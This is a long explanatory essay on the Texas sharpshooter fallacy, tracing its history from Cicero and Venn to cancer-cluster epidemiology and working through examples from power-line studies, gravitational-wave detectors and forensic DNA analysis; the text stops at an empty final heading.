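# The Texas sharpshooter fallacy: where the name comes from, what the fallacy is and why it misleads

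## What the fallacy is and where the story comes from

The Texas sharpshooter fallacy is a mistake in weighing evidence, named after a joke. A Texan fires his rifle at the side of a barn without aiming. He then paints a target around the bullet holes and calls the neighbours over. They see the holes in the bull's-eye and take him for the best shot in the state.

A person commits the fallacy by picking a pattern out of some data and then treating the same data as evidence for that pattern, as if somebody had named it beforehand. In the joke one man paints and others are fooled. In ordinary life the painter and the neighbour are often the same person, someone who finds a striking pattern and is honestly struck by it. The reasoning runs like this:

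1. Someone gathers data.
2. They look through the data and pick out a pattern.
3. They work out how improbable that pattern would be if only chance were at work, as though they had named it before looking.
4. The probability comes out very small, so they reject chance and accept some other explanation, such as skill with a rifle or a poison in the water.

The error is to calculate how unlikely a pattern is as if it were the only candidate, when the person would have accepted many others. Gathering data and noticing patterns in them is fine. Suppose a coin, tossed ten times, gives heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, tails. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing exactly that sequence. The result would be remarkable and need explaining if someone had written the sequence down an hour before the tosses, but not if they wrote it down afterwards, because every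 other sequence is just as unlikely and one of them had to come up.

The fallacy is a mistake about how well the data support a conclusion, and the conclusion may still be true. The Texan may be a fine shot, but his barn gives the neighbours no reason to think so.

An a priori hypothesis is one fixed before anyone has seen the data used to test it. A post hoc hypothesis is one that somebody forms or chooses because of what they saw in the data, even if the idea itself is older. For example, a doctor may have known for years that some solvents cause cancer, but if she thinks of solvents only when she notices that her patients live near a dry cleaner's, her hypothesis about those patients is post hoc.

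Statisticians call a result significant when chance alone would produce a result of that kind less often than some set rate, commonly 5% of the time. Nine or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin turn up about 1% of the time, so they count as significant for someone who set out to test whether the coin favours heads. The probability depends on which results count as "of that kind". If the same person would have been equally impressed by nine or more tails, it rises to about 2%, and it grows with every further pattern they would have accepted.

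Data support one explanation over another when they are more probable under the first than under the second, so even a very small probability under chance is not by itself evidence against chance. If a small target is painted before the shooting starts, a marksman will usually hit it and a careless shooter hardly ever will, so a hit favours marksmanship. If the target is painted around a bullet hole afterwards, the hole will be in the middle whoever fired, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

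### A ring round every hole, or round the tightest group

The joke has two versions. In one, the Texan paints a separate target around each bullet hole. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers's 2018 post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter*, quotes this version from an article on DNA evidence by W. C. Thompson, in which the Texan's neighbours think it extremely improbable that anyone could hit every target dead centre. In the other version, the wall is full of holes and the Texan paints a single ring around the spot where they are closest together. Barry Popik's *Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy*, a collection of early printed uses of the phrase, quotes a 1995 New York Times television review in which the shooter circles one cluster and ignores the many shots that hit elsewhere.

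The difference matters. A shooter who paints a ring round every hole cannot miss, so there is nothing to calculate. If he paints one ring round the tightest group, we can ask whether that group is tighter than chance can easily account for. Random shots do not spread evenly over a wall, so some group will always be tighter than the rest. We therefore need to work out how tight the tightest group anywhere on the wall would be if he fired at random. It is tempting to work out only how many random shots would land inside the ring he painted, but that ignores the other places where the tightest group could have formed.

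Some versions of the story don't mention any stray shots. Decision Science News' *The Texas sharpshooter story*, for example, begins with a Texan called Joe, whose barn has a chalk target with tightly grouped holes in the bull's-eye. Taken literally, those holes are evidence that Joe has a steady hand, because he put all his bullets into one small patch, wherever he drew the ring afterwards. For the joke to work, the wall must have stray holes or a ring around every hole.

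Popular definitions are looser than the one above. Fallacy Files' *The Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy* describes the fallacy as a leap from a cluster to a cause. It gives two objections to this leap. The cluster may be due to chance, or it may have a different cause, as when cases of a contagious disease gather around a carrier. Both objections are sound, but blaming the wrong cause is a separate mistake, which people can make just as easily about a cluster they predicted. Logically Fallacious' *Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy* is broader still, defining the fallacy as attending to similarities and ignoring differences. That definition covers most selective reading and leaves out the point of the joke, which is that the shooter paints the target after firing.

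### The story before Texas

The Texan first appeared in print in 1977, in a paper by the epidemiologist Seymour Grufferman, but the trick is much older. Wagenmakers, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, looked for its origin, and the oldest text he considered is Cicero's *De divinatione* ("On Divination"), from about 44 BC. Harland (2023), in *Assyrians, Chaldeans, Egyptians, Celts, and others*, describes the work as an imaginary debate between Cicero and his brother Quintus. In it, Cicero explains away dreams that come true by asking who can shoot at a mark all day long and not occasionally hit it. People dream almost every night, so now and then a dream will match what happens next.

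He adds a comparison with dice, saying that anyone who plays often will sometimes make a Venus throw. WIST, an online collection of quotations, explains this as four knucklebones that each land on a different face. If the four faces came up equally often, about one cast in eleven would be a Venus, and a player with twenty casts would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one. Real knucklebones are lopsided, so the true figures differ, but Cicero is still right that we don't need the goddess to explain a Venus throw.

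A 2009 German thesis by C. Menke proposes that Cicero's example is already the sharpshooter fallacy. Wagenmakers disagrees, and he seems right. Cicero's target is fixed before the first shot, and the hit looks impressive because there were many attempts and the misses go unmentioned. The Texan needs only one shot because he moves the target afterward. Wagenmakers's modern example of Cicero's method is a three-minute video of a young man throwing ping-pong balls into cups from absurd distances. It shows 67 successes and no misses, and apparently took about three years to make. The two tricks are most alike when the Texan has a whole wall of holes to choose from, since having many possible targets for one round of shooting has much the same effect as taking many shots at one target.

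In a Jewish fable, an archer draws the target after he shoots. The fable is traditionally credited to Jacob ben Wolf Kranz (1741–1804), a preacher known as the Dubner Maggid and famous for his parables. Yehoshua Heshel Levin tells it in a note in *Aliyot Eliyahu*, a Hebrew biography of the Talmudic scholar Elijah of Vilna, the Vilna Gaon. The Gaon, ailing at seventy-one, had sent for Kranz to cheer him up, and asked how he found a fitting parable for a verse so fast. Kranz answered with a parable about a nobleman who spends years in a city studying archery and learns to land his arrows near the centre, but never exactly on it. On his way home, the nobleman passes through a small village and sees targets with every arrow in the true centre. He finds the archer, a villager, and begs to be taught. The villager explains that he shoots first and then draws the circle around the arrow with a pair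 of compasses. Kranz said that he did the same, explaining the verse first and then drawing the parable around it.

The nobleman makes the same mistake as the Texan's neighbours, but Kranz uses the fable to describe his own craft cheerfully, not to warn against the mistake. A retelling in the Jewish Press (2026) has the same moral, which is to decide on the point and then build the story around it. That is good advice for a preacher, who does not present the close fit between story and point as proof of anything.

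In a second post, *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter II* (2024), Wagenmakers reports an email from a reader, Yaakov M. Shurkin, who pointed him to the fable in a Hebrew book first printed in 1856. Wagenmakers does not name the book, but it appears to be Levin's, because he gives the note's number as 116 and Levin's note has the same number in an 1885 printing. Rabbis' letters at the front of Levin's book are dated 1854 and 1855, which is consistent with a first printing in 1856. The book appeared 52 years after Kranz died and 59 years after the Gaon did, and the note names no witness to their conversation. Kranz may well have told the story, but people may also have credited it to him because he was famous for his parables.

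### Venn's barn door

John Venn, the Cambridge logician after whom the Venn diagram is named, used the chalked target as an example of bad reasoning in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). It appears in the second section of the twelfth chapter, "Fallacies". A man points to a small target chalked on a barn door, with a bullet hole through the centre, and tells some spectators that he fired the shot from an old fowling-piece at a hundred yards. What he says is true, but he had aimed only in a general way at the door and chalked the target round the hole afterwards.

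In Venn's view, a probability describes how often some feature turns up in a long series of similar events, so a single event has no probability until somebody puts it in a class. The shot at the barn belongs both to the class of shots that hit a barn door, which are common, and to the class of shots that hit one particular small patch of wood, which are rare. The error comes from "choosing the class to which to refer an event" after it has happened, calling the event rare because of that choice, and then imagining that one would have felt the same surprise beforehand. Venn thought that choosing the class afterwards need do no harm if people chose with care, but that often they did not. The man with the chalk deceives on purpose, but Venn believed that people often deceive in the same way without realising it. Logically Fallacious, by contrast, calls the fallacy generally deliberate.

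He first applies the idea to an argument by the theologian Butler about the history of Caesar. Butler had picked out a series of events from the record and imagined someone guessing them all correctly without it. The odds against that are enormous, but they are no reason to doubt the history, because historians relied on evidence rather than guessing.

Venn next considers throwing sixes with a pair of dice four times running. The odds against this are 36 × 36 × 36 × 36 − 1 to 1, or 1,679,615 to 1. After it has happened, people will still call it very unlikely, and Venn separates three things they might mean. They may mean that anyone guessing the result beforehand would have been right once in 1,679,616 times. They may have heard about the throw from someone else, and mean that reports of this sort are seldom true. Or they may mean that such a run seldom comes from fair dice. Each is a legitimate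 thought with its own statistics behind it. A footnote in the chapter defines the fallacy more exactly as taking the statistics that belong to guessing and drawing from them a conclusion about the truth of the report or the cause of the event.

This account is more precise than the joke because it allows for reasonable suspicion after the fact. If the two dice can be told apart, any other exact series of four throws is as improbable as four double sixes, yet only some series make people check the dice. They are right to check after four double sixes, because dice loaded to fall on six would produce that run every time, and fair dice would produce it once in 1,679,616 tries. Venn would not have put a number on the suspicion, because he thought nobody could obtain statistics on how often such runs had come from fair dice and how often not. He preferred to judge from the circumstances of the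 case.

In another of his examples, he hides a banknote in a book in a large library and leaves the room. Someone later tells him that a stranger came in, walked straight to that book and took it away. This would be a rare coincidence if the stranger was innocent, so it is fair to wonder whether the stranger knew about the money, though rarity alone is no reason to disbelieve that it happened. If the library has 10,000 books, a random choice finds the right one once in 10,000 times, while a thief who knows where to look finds it every time. The suspicion is post hoc because nobody had predicted the theft, but the target was set in advance in the sense that the banknote was in the book before the stranger arrived.

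Venn's book reached a second edition in 1876 and a third, largely rewritten, in 1888. Its chapter on fallacies had included the story of the chalked target for 111 years when Grufferman's Texan appeared, but it is unknown whether the Texan's story descends from Venn's. Popik quotes a version of the archer's fable from the magazine Jewish Currents that has a prince with shooting medals, a barefoot boy of about twelve, a barn and a piece of chalk. Very few changes could also have turned that fable into the Texan's joke. These resemblances are weak evidence, since anyone who searches old books for a likeness will probably find one.

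The archer story appeared in print in 1856, according to Wagenmakers, and Venn's version followed in 1866. Much of the rest is guesswork. In 2018 Wagenmakers gave Venn his "vote" for the earliest key reference, and in 2024 he moved it to Kranz, which assumes that Kranz really told the fable in the 1790s. He also suspects that some ancient Greek philosopher deserves the credit, and he remains convinced that people in antiquity must have known the story, but he has no text to support this. One of his early clues was that people speak of painting the target around the arrow, which suggested to him that the story is older than gunpowder. The archer in Levin's note is weak evidence for that, because the fable is attributed to a preacher who lived centuries after armies began using guns.

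## How epidemiologists named it and how it spread, 1977 to today

The Texas sharpshooter story entered print in 1977, in a paper by Seymour Grufferman in the journal *Cancer*. The paper was about Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, but Grufferman also used the story to warn about several dramatic reports of leukaemia clusters. A cluster is a larger number of cases than expected within some boundary of place, time or group. In these reports, somebody first noticed two or more cases in one locality, and investigators then chose the area and period that made the cluster stand out most. Grufferman compared this to the version of the story in which the sharpshooter draws a separate target around each bullet hole.

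He concluded that such clusters show cases can fall close together in place and time, but that nobody can tell from them whether anything more than chance was involved. He did not claim that the clusters were due to chance.

The 1977 version seems to have mentioned Texas, although Popik writes that it did not. Decision Science News quotes a passage from the paper that contains the words "Texas sharpshooter", and Popik reprints that passage himself. Nobody has documented why the man is a Texan, but it may simply be because Texans have a reputation for tall tales. An Arizona newspaper told the same joke in October 1982 about a rifleman in an unnamed small town.

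The story settled before its name did. Grufferman's comparison reappeared almost word for word in 1982 in David Schottenfeld and Joseph Fraumeni's textbook *Cancer Epidemiology and Prevention*, which called the problem the "Texas sharpshooter effect". According to *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman also used the joke in his keynote at a 1989 conference on disease clusters. He argued that studies of single clusters teach little about disease, partly because investigators choose which population to study by working backwards from the cases. The earliest use of "fallacy" in Popik's collection is from a 1992 book on neural tube defects, which credits the story to Grufferman. A 1995 New York Times television review used "problem" instead.

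The phrase reached a much larger public in February 1999, when the New Yorker published *The Cancer-Cluster Myth* by Atul Gawande, then a surgical resident. Gawande (1999) explained that people first notice the cases, such as four cancer patients on one street, and only then decide which population the cases belong to. Two months later, USA Today reported that experts had a name for "false clusters". This was a stronger claim than Grufferman's, which had left the question open.

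### How a boundary makes an excess

A boundary drawn around known cases includes all the patients and leaves out most of the healthy people. Suppose a town of 8,000 would normally have four cases of some cancer in ten years, and has exactly four. The four patients happen to live in the same few streets, among 400 people. Those streets would normally have 0.2 cases in ten years, so anyone who draws the line around them finds twenty times the expected number. If all four diagnoses came within two and a half years, and the investigator counts only those years, the expected number falls to 0.05 and the ratio rises to eighty. Yet the town has had no more cancer than normal. An investigator can still reasonably ask how often four patients would live so close together by chance, but the ratio doesn't measure that.

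*Currents of Fear* (1995), a documentary from the American public television series Frontline, shows the same thing happening with a real map. Parents in Omaha had found four postal districts with two to three times the average amount of cancer, all crisscrossed by power lines. Only three of the patients on their map lived within 300 feet of a line, and the magnetic field from a line fades to a tiny level within that distance. The ring on the parents' map did not include another densely populated district a few miles away, which was also crisscrossed by lines but had five cases, less than half the expected number.

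People can also decide which diseases count after seeing the cases. Gawande describes a cluster in McFarland, a Californian farming town of 6,400 people where childhood cancer was four times as common as expected. The eleven children with cancer had nine kinds of it, which makes a single cause less likely. In Los Alamos, New Mexico, a resident learned of seven brain cancers in one small neighbourhood, but some had begun in other organs and spread to the brain.

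A badly drawn boundary can also hide a real cluster. In *Cancer Cluster Investigations*, Goodman, LaKind and colleagues (2014) point out that people usually hear about cases through neighbours and friends, so the boundary reflects whom they know rather than who was exposed to the possible cause. It may leave out patients who belong to the cluster, or exposed people who stayed healthy.

### What the investigations found

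The 2012 review by Goodman and colleagues covers investigations by American state and federal agencies between January 1990 and September 2011. It includes only investigations of residential clusters that began because somebody suspected too much cancer. The reviewers found public reports of 428 investigations in 38 states, covering 567 cancers of concern, since one investigation could look into several. The agencies confirmed an excess for 72 of the 567, or 13%. Investigators reported some link with a suspected exposure in three investigations and found a clear cause in one.

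The cluster around Charleston, South Carolina, involved cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard, and doctors already knew that asbestos caused this cancer in shipyard workers. The investigation found the cause but added nothing new to what was known about cancer. The cluster was largely occupational, although it was noticed because of where the patients lived.

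Even some of the 72 confirmed excesses are probably due to chance. "Confirmed" generally meant that the excess was statistically significant, and in Texas it meant only that the agency thought the cluster deserved further attention. When officials test for an excess using the cases that raised the alarm, they are testing a population that someone picked because it seemed unusual. Alan Bender of Minnesota's health department and two colleagues compared this to choosing lottery numbers after the draw.

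The review missed investigations that agencies never published, including many in New York, but these are unlikely to change its findings much. One health department that could not share its reports told the reviewers that it had conducted over 300 investigations without identifying a cause. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also found no well-established cause for any of the 108 community cancer clusters it investigated between 1961 and 1982.

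Britt, Beam and colleagues (2026) give newer figures from the US Air Force in *A Standardized Approach to Non-Infectious Disease Cluster Investigations*. They describe eight inquiries from 2023 and 2024, two of which led to full studies. In one of the others, a reserve unit on a closed and polluted base listed 18 people who had developed various cancers over ten years. The epidemiologists calculated that a population like that would normally have about 50 cases. Britt and colleagues also cite the 2012 review, but misreport its result as 72 confirmed out of 576 investigations. The correct number is 567, and it counts cancers rather than investigations.

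### Woburn, DES and the complaint about the label

Failure to find a cause does not prove that a cluster arose by chance. *Rethinking the "Cancer-Cluster Myth"* (Center for Health Journalism, 2013) argues that a small community may have too few cases for a study to detect a real cause. Its example is a childhood cancer cluster in a small Nevada town, which federal agencies investigated at length without finding a cause. The article puts the chance that the cluster was a coincidence at 1 in 232 million. That figure is too low if it ignores all the other towns, cancers and periods in which people could have found a cluster. But even with two million such opportunities, the odds would be roughly 1 in 116, and chance would remain a poor explanation.

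Some critics think the sharpshooter label makes it too easy to dismiss such clusters. Kennedy (1999), in *The New Yorker ignores leukemia in Woburn*, complained that Gawande had left out the best-known counterexample. In Woburn, Massachusetts, 21 children developed leukaemia between 1969 and 1986, about four times the expected number. The state health department concluded in 1996 that the leukaemia was strongly associated with water from two polluted wells, which had closed in 1979, and that the risk was greater for children whose mothers drank the water while pregnant. Suzanne Condon, who directed the department's environmental health bureau, thought it "ridiculous" to believe that Woburn's cases were due to chance. Gawande had interviewed her for more than an hour but used none of the interview.

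She may well be right about chance, but that does not settle whether the wells were responsible. A commentator on Lagakos and colleagues' study of the town, *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water*, accepted that there was an excess but denied that the study had linked it to the wells. The wells supplied East Woburn, where the cluster was centred, so anything else peculiar to that side of town would also correlate with leukaemia. The excess also continued after 1979, but in West Woburn.

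The 2012 review reports a later analysis that compared children with and without leukaemia over four periods of possible exposure. The estimated odds of leukaemia were 8.33 times as high with exposure during pregnancy as without it. However, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.73 to 94.67, which includes 1, meaning no effect. Risk did rise significantly with the amount of exposure during pregnancy. Exposure between birth and diagnosis was not associated with leukaemia.

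A risk that rises with exposure is better evidence than a ring drawn on a map, because it comes from comparing people inside the ring with each other. But the researchers examined four periods and had few cases. In the third investigation to report a link, at Toms River, New Jersey, the association appeared in girls but not boys, whereas Woburn's excess was in boys. Kennedy was right that an article on cancer clusters should have discussed Woburn. Gawande could still be right that no residential investigation in the United States had convincingly identified an environmental cause, because the evidence against the wells is suggestive but not convincing.

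The critics have a stronger example in the drug diethylstilbestrol, or DES. In the late 1960s the pathologist Arthur Herbst saw eight patients aged 15 to 22 with clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina and cervix previously unknown at that age. His 1971 study connected the disease with DES, which the patients' mothers had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage, and later studies confirmed the link. Herbst noticed the cases before he suspected the drug, so his hypothesis was post hoc, but anyone who had dismissed it as sharpshooting would have missed a real danger.

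Gawande tells this story himself and explains that the disease was extremely rare. When the expected number of cases is close to zero, even a few cases are a large excess, however wide the boundary. He also distinguishes neighbourhood clusters from clusters in a workplace or among patients who took the same medicine, because only the latter two usually involve heavy exposure. Raymond Neutra, a Californian health official, calculated that a carcinogen would have to reach people at 70% of the maximum tolerated dose for a whole year to make a cancer seven times as common. Such exposure can happen in chemotherapy and some factories, but hardly ever in neighbourhoods.

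Other clusters have led to discoveries too. *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster* lists the links between vinyl chloride and a rare liver cancer and between HIV and Kaposi sarcoma. According to the paper, investigators rarely find a common cause later if none is apparent from the initial inquiries.

The complaint is therefore valid against the term "false clusters" but not against Grufferman, who said only that we cannot tell from such clusters whether chance produced them. A cluster that someone noticed first and measured afterwards can still be a good reason to look for a cause.

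### What the lists of fallacies made of it

The phrase soon spread beyond cancer clusters. In 2007 Anna Goodman applied it to measures of how fast a disease advances, in a letter to the British medical journal BMJ titled *Beware the "Texas sharp shooter" in rate ratios of progression*. In 2012 Decision Science News applied it to psychology papers in which ten studies in a row confirm the same hypothesis, because readers cannot tell whether the researchers chose the hypothesis before or after seeing the results.

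Writers on reasoning also adopted the term, but they disagreed about what the mistake was. Robert Todd Carroll's *Skeptic's Dictionary* treats it as a mistake of perception, describing the fallacy as the epidemiologists' name for the clustering illusion, the tendency to see patterns in random events. Carroll relies on Gawande but overstates his claim. Gawande wrote of hundreds of published investigations of residential clusters, while Carroll writes of thousands of studies of cancer clusters, none of which convincingly identified an environmental cause. Omitting "residential" matters because workplace clusters had been traced to asbestos and vinyl chloride.

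Gary Curtis, in the Fallacy Files, says the error is jumping from a cluster to a cause, while Bo Bennett, in Logically Fallacious, says it is ignoring differences. Mark Forshaw's *Critical Thinking for Psychology* (2012) uses the example of Nostradamus's prophecies, which readers match to events after they happen. W. C. Thompson, in an article on DNA evidence, also says the error lies in the timing, and calls it "post hoc target shifting".

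The choice of definition affects what a person should do next. Someone who has named the wrong cause needs to compare it with other possible causes, and someone who has ignored differences needs to look at the rest of the evidence. Someone who formed the hypothesis too late needs new data, because the old data can't test it fairly.

Curtis's Fallacy Files has a separate entry, *The Multiple Comparisons Fallacy*, for the error of running many tests and reporting only the ones that succeed. In it, a shooter draws the bull's-eye first, fires twenty times at random, hits it once and hides the nineteen misses. This shooter closely resembles Cicero's archer. Curtis's example of the error is a Swedish study of power lines, which other writers use to illustrate the Texas sharpshooter fallacy.

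### The Swedish study and its 800 comparisons

In the usual telling, Swedish researchers checked people who lived near high-voltage power lines for more than 800 medical conditions. They found that childhood leukaemia was four times as common near the lines as further away, and they announced a link. With so many conditions, the story goes, they were almost certain to find a difference in at least one by chance.

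Feychting and Ahlbom (1993), in *Magnetic fields and cancer in children residing near Swedish high-voltage power lines*, tested whether the magnetic fields from power lines increase cancer in children. They identified 142 children with cancer among everyone under 16 who had lived within 300 metres of the largest lines between 1960 and 1985. Of these, 39 had leukaemia and 33 had tumours of the central nervous system. They compared these children with 558 others chosen at random from the same population, who had also lived near the lines, to see whether the children with cancer had lived in stronger fields.

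The number 800 comes from Frontline, which counted nearly 800 risk ratios in the researchers' longer report, *Magnetic fields and cancer in people* (1992). A risk ratio is the rate of a disease among more exposed people divided by the rate among less exposed people. The report has 82 tables and also covers adults, but only for leukaemia and brain tumours. The researchers measured some fields and calculated others from old records of the current in the lines, for the time of diagnosis and for one, five and ten years before it. Each combination of disease, date, method and cut-off gives another ratio, so a few diseases can produce hundreds of ratios. People who write of 800 conditions have mistaken the ratios for diseases.

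The study still faces a fair objection from John Moulder, a radiation researcher who appeared in the film. He said that so many comparisons would produce many significant results by chance. At the usual 5% level, 800 comparisons would give about 40 such results on average, 20 in each direction. (Moulder said 5% in each direction, which Curtis corrects.) Moulder added that he could pick ratios from the long report that seemed to prove power lines protect children from leukaemia.

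Microwave News' *The Science and Politics of the EMF Puzzle*, an openly partisan reply to the film, points out that Moulder was a consultant to electric utilities. It quotes Ahlbom's defence that epidemiologists must run many analyses to see whether their results are consistent. Earlier studies had already linked power lines to childhood cancer, which is a good answer to the charge that he and Feychting picked leukaemia out of a list of 800 diseases after seeing their data.

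It is a weaker answer to the charge that Feychting and Ahlbom had room to choose. Their stated hypothesis was about childhood cancer in general, although Microwave News describes the study as a search for a link with leukaemia. They found no support for the hypothesis in all childhood cancers combined, and no association for lymphoma or tumours of the central nervous system. Olsen and colleagues (1992) noted that a Swedish study from 1986 had found nearly the reverse, with more brain tumours near power lines and somewhat less leukaemia.

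The fourfold risk that made the news also depends on where one draws the line between strong and weak fields. With a cut-off of 0.2 microtesla, the estimated risk of leukaemia was 2.7 times as high among the more exposed children, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 6.3. With a cut-off of 0.3, it was 3.8 times as high, with an interval from 1.4 to 9.3. Unlike the Texan in the story, Feychting and Ahlbom published both figures, along with the cancers for which they found no association. If they moved the cut-off because they had seen the results, the higher figure deserves less trust than its interval suggests.

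## Why a target drawn afterwards proves so little

When someone picks a result after seeing the data, how much less we should trust it depends on what else they could have picked. We can't count those alternatives exactly for the Swedish power-line study, but we can for a barn.

### One bullet

Suppose a man fires one bullet at the wall, which is divided into 100 equal patches. He is either a perfect shot, who always hits the patch he aims at, or a careless one, whose bullet is equally likely to land in any of the 100. Before he fires, his neighbours think there is a 10% chance that he is a perfect shot.

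They can use Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how far the shot should change their minds. They first write the 10% as odds of 1 to 9, then multiply these odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if he is a perfect shot than if he is a careless one.

Suppose a neighbour chalks a cross on one patch, say number 37, and the man then hits it. A perfect shot would do this every time and a careless one once in 100 times, so the Bayes factor is 100. The odds that the man is a perfect shot rise from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of about 92%.

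Suppose he fires first, the bullet lands in patch 37, and he chalks the cross around the hole. A careless shooter had a 1 in 100 chance of hitting that patch. So did a perfect shot, because he could have aimed anywhere and the neighbours have no reason to think he preferred one patch to another. The Bayes factor is 1, so the probability stays at 10%.

The man may protest that he was aiming at that patch. A perfect shot aiming there would be 100 times more likely to hit it than someone shooting carelessly. But before the shot, the neighbours had no reason to expect him to aim at that patch rather than any other. They gave a 10% chance to his being a perfect shot, and spread over 100 possible aims, that leaves 0.1% for "a perfect shot who aims at patch 37". The hole raises that figure to 10%, but it also rules out the 99 other versions, in which he was a perfect shot aiming somewhere else and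 which together had 9.9%. The chance that he is a perfect shot is therefore still 10%.

All this assumes that a perfect shot was equally likely to aim at any patch. Suppose instead that patch 37 has a big dark knot in the wood, and a perfect shot would choose the knot half the time. The Bayes factor for a hole in the knot is then 50, and the neighbours should be about 85% sure that he is a perfect shot, even though nobody named the knot beforehand. A hole in any plain patch would reduce the 10% to about 5%. Venn's four double sixes are suspicious for the same reason, since a cheat would probably want sixes. In real cases, it is hard to judge how likely someone was to aim for a result without being influenced by having seen it.

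### A hundred bullets

In the other version of the joke, the wall is full of holes and the Texan rings the tightest group. Suppose a careless shooter fires 100 bullets at the 100 patches, so that each patch gets one on average. These are the chances of finding several holes in the same patch:

| Holes in the patch | In a patch named beforehand | In at least one of the 100 patches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 87% |
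| 5 or more | 0.34% | 30% |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | 5% |
| 7 or more | 0.007% | 0.7% |

Four holes in a patch named before the shooting would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it is normal for careless shooting to leave four holes in whichever patch has the most. Seven holes would be surprising in any patch, so a group can be tight enough to count as evidence even if the shooter drew the ring afterwards.

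A short formula gives roughly the same answers. If each test has probability α of a false alarm, the probability that k independent tests produce none is (1 − α)^k, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)^k. Statisticians call this the familywise error rate. For twenty independent tests at the 5% level, it is 64%. For four holes on the barn, the formula gives 84% rather than 87% because the patches are not quite independent. A bullet that misses one patch has to land in another.

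Gawande reported a calculation of this kind by Raymond Neutra, the Californian health official. California had about 5,000 census tracts, which are small areas used in the census, and a typical cancer registry distinguishes 80 cancers. Neutra expected 2,750 tracts to have a statistically significant excess of at least one cancer by chance alone. Gawande does not give the significance level, and Neutra may have reached his number another way, but a 1% level reproduces it. With 80 cancers, 1 − 0.99^80 is 55%, and 55% of 5,000 is 2,750. At the 5% level, 98% of the tracts would have an excess of at least one cancer.

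*Clusters*, Dini's 2001 column for the metal-plating trade, gives another version of Neutra's count, in which 17% of 29,000 American towns and census tracts have a chance excess of at least one of the 80 cancers in any decade. That makes 4,930 clusters. The 17% would require a much stricter threshold than the other version, about 0.2% for each cancer, so the two percentages are better read as illustrations than as measurements. Either way, the country should have thousands of clusters with no cause in common.

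Gawande then makes an easy mistake. He writes that if you check your neighbourhood for a *specific* cancer, the chances are better than even that you will find an elevated rate. If the reconstruction is right, the chance is only 1% for a cancer you name in advance. It is better than even only if you check all 80 cancers and count an elevated rate in any of them.

### One hour in twenty-four

Physicists have made the same mistake. The EXPLORER and NAUTILUS detectors were built to pick up gravitational waves, ripples in space and time. The group running them examined 90 days of data from 2001 and found 31 events that both detectors had registered together. They sorted the events by sidereal hour (time measured by the stars), because waves from a fixed direction should turn up at the same sidereal hours each day. Hour 3 had four events, while background noise would have produced 0.9 on average.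 The group did not claim a discovery, but called the excess significant.

Noise alone would produce four or more events in that particular hour only 1.35% of the time. Finn objected in *No statistical excess in EXPLORER/NAUTILUS observations in the year 2001* that the group had examined 24 hours and would have been just as interested in an excess in any other hour. The chance that noise would produce four or more events in at least one of the 24 hours is 1 − (1 − 0.0135)^24, or 27.8%.

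The group also pointed out that hours 3 and 4 together had seven events against an expected 1.7, and that the detectors were then well placed to receive waves from the plane of our galaxy. Finn replied that the group had thought of this pair only after noticing hour 3. The detectors' sensitivity to the galactic plane hardly changes between hours 1 and 6, so the same explanation would have suited hour 3 combined with any of five other hours. In 21.6% of cases, noise would make at least one of those five look as busy as hour 4. Finn regarded this as a minimum, since nobody can list all the other associations the group might have found convincing.

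He may have slightly underrated the pair by judging hour 4 separately. Noise would put seven or more events in that particular pair about 0.2% of the time, and it would produce a result that rare somewhere among the 24 single hours and 24 adjacent pairs at most 9% of the time. The pair is more interesting than hour 3 alone but still well short of a discovery, and the 9% figure rises if the group would also have accepted three busy hours in a row.

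### Moving the target in a DNA laboratory

Finn could at least count the hours, but with DNA evidence the edge of the target can move without anyone noticing. *Painting the Target Around the Matching Profile*, the 2009 article by W. C. Thompson that Bayesian Spectacles quotes, applies the sharpshooter's story to such evidence.

*Forensic DNA Statistics*, a later article by Thompson, Mueller and Krane (2012), explains how this happens. A laboratory compares DNA from the crime scene with a suspect's at a dozen or more places on the genome. At each place a person has two genetic variants, one from each parent. If the sample is clear and the suspect has all the same variants, the analyst can calculate how often a random person would match. In the article's example, which uses three places, one person in 4,592 would match.

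Very small or damaged DNA samples are harder to interpret because the test can miss variants that are there. In one sexual assault case, the defendant had variants 8 and 14 at one place, but the sample showed only 8. The laboratory decided that the 14 had "dropped out" and that he could still be the source. That may have been true, but the laboratory reached this conclusion partly because he would not have matched otherwise. The sample could equally have come from someone who had inherited an 8 from both parents.

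Suppose that variant 8 makes up 10% of the variants at that place in the population. Then 1% of people have two copies of it, and a match under the strict rule has a Bayes factor of about 100. If the analyst will also accept anyone with one 8 and something else, 19% of people qualify and the Bayes factor falls to about 5, even if the true source would always pass. Accepting such people can be reasonable, but it is a mistake to still quote 1% as the share of people who would match.

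Thompson and colleagues doubt that even the wider count would be wide enough. They think the laboratory would probably have found an explanation if the defendant had failed to match somewhere else too. They compare counting the people the test could include to measuring a rubber band, because the result depends on how far someone is willing to stretch it. They also describe a study in which Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 qualified analysts the DNA results from a Georgia rape case without the other facts of the case. Twelve excluded the man who had been convicted, four found the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analyst that he could be a contributor.

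Choosing among test runs can have a similar effect. In a Belfast case, a laboratory tested a swab from a mobile phone three times, with slightly different results. A company's software calculated that the three results together were 24,000 times more probable if the defendant had contributed to the sample than if he had not. The company instead reported a figure of six billion, based on the one run that its president said he considered the most informative.

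One remedy is to make analysts draw the target first. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) describes a procedure called sequential unmasking. The analyst first studies the crime sample and lists every combination of variants that a contributor might have. The analyst then sees the DNA profiles of people whose presence is expected, such as the victim, and revises the list before seeing the suspect's profile. This order stops the suspect's profile from influencing which combinations go on the list. Some opportunity for bias remains, because someone may still have to judge how likely it is that a variant dropped out if the suspect was the source.

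### Shooting again

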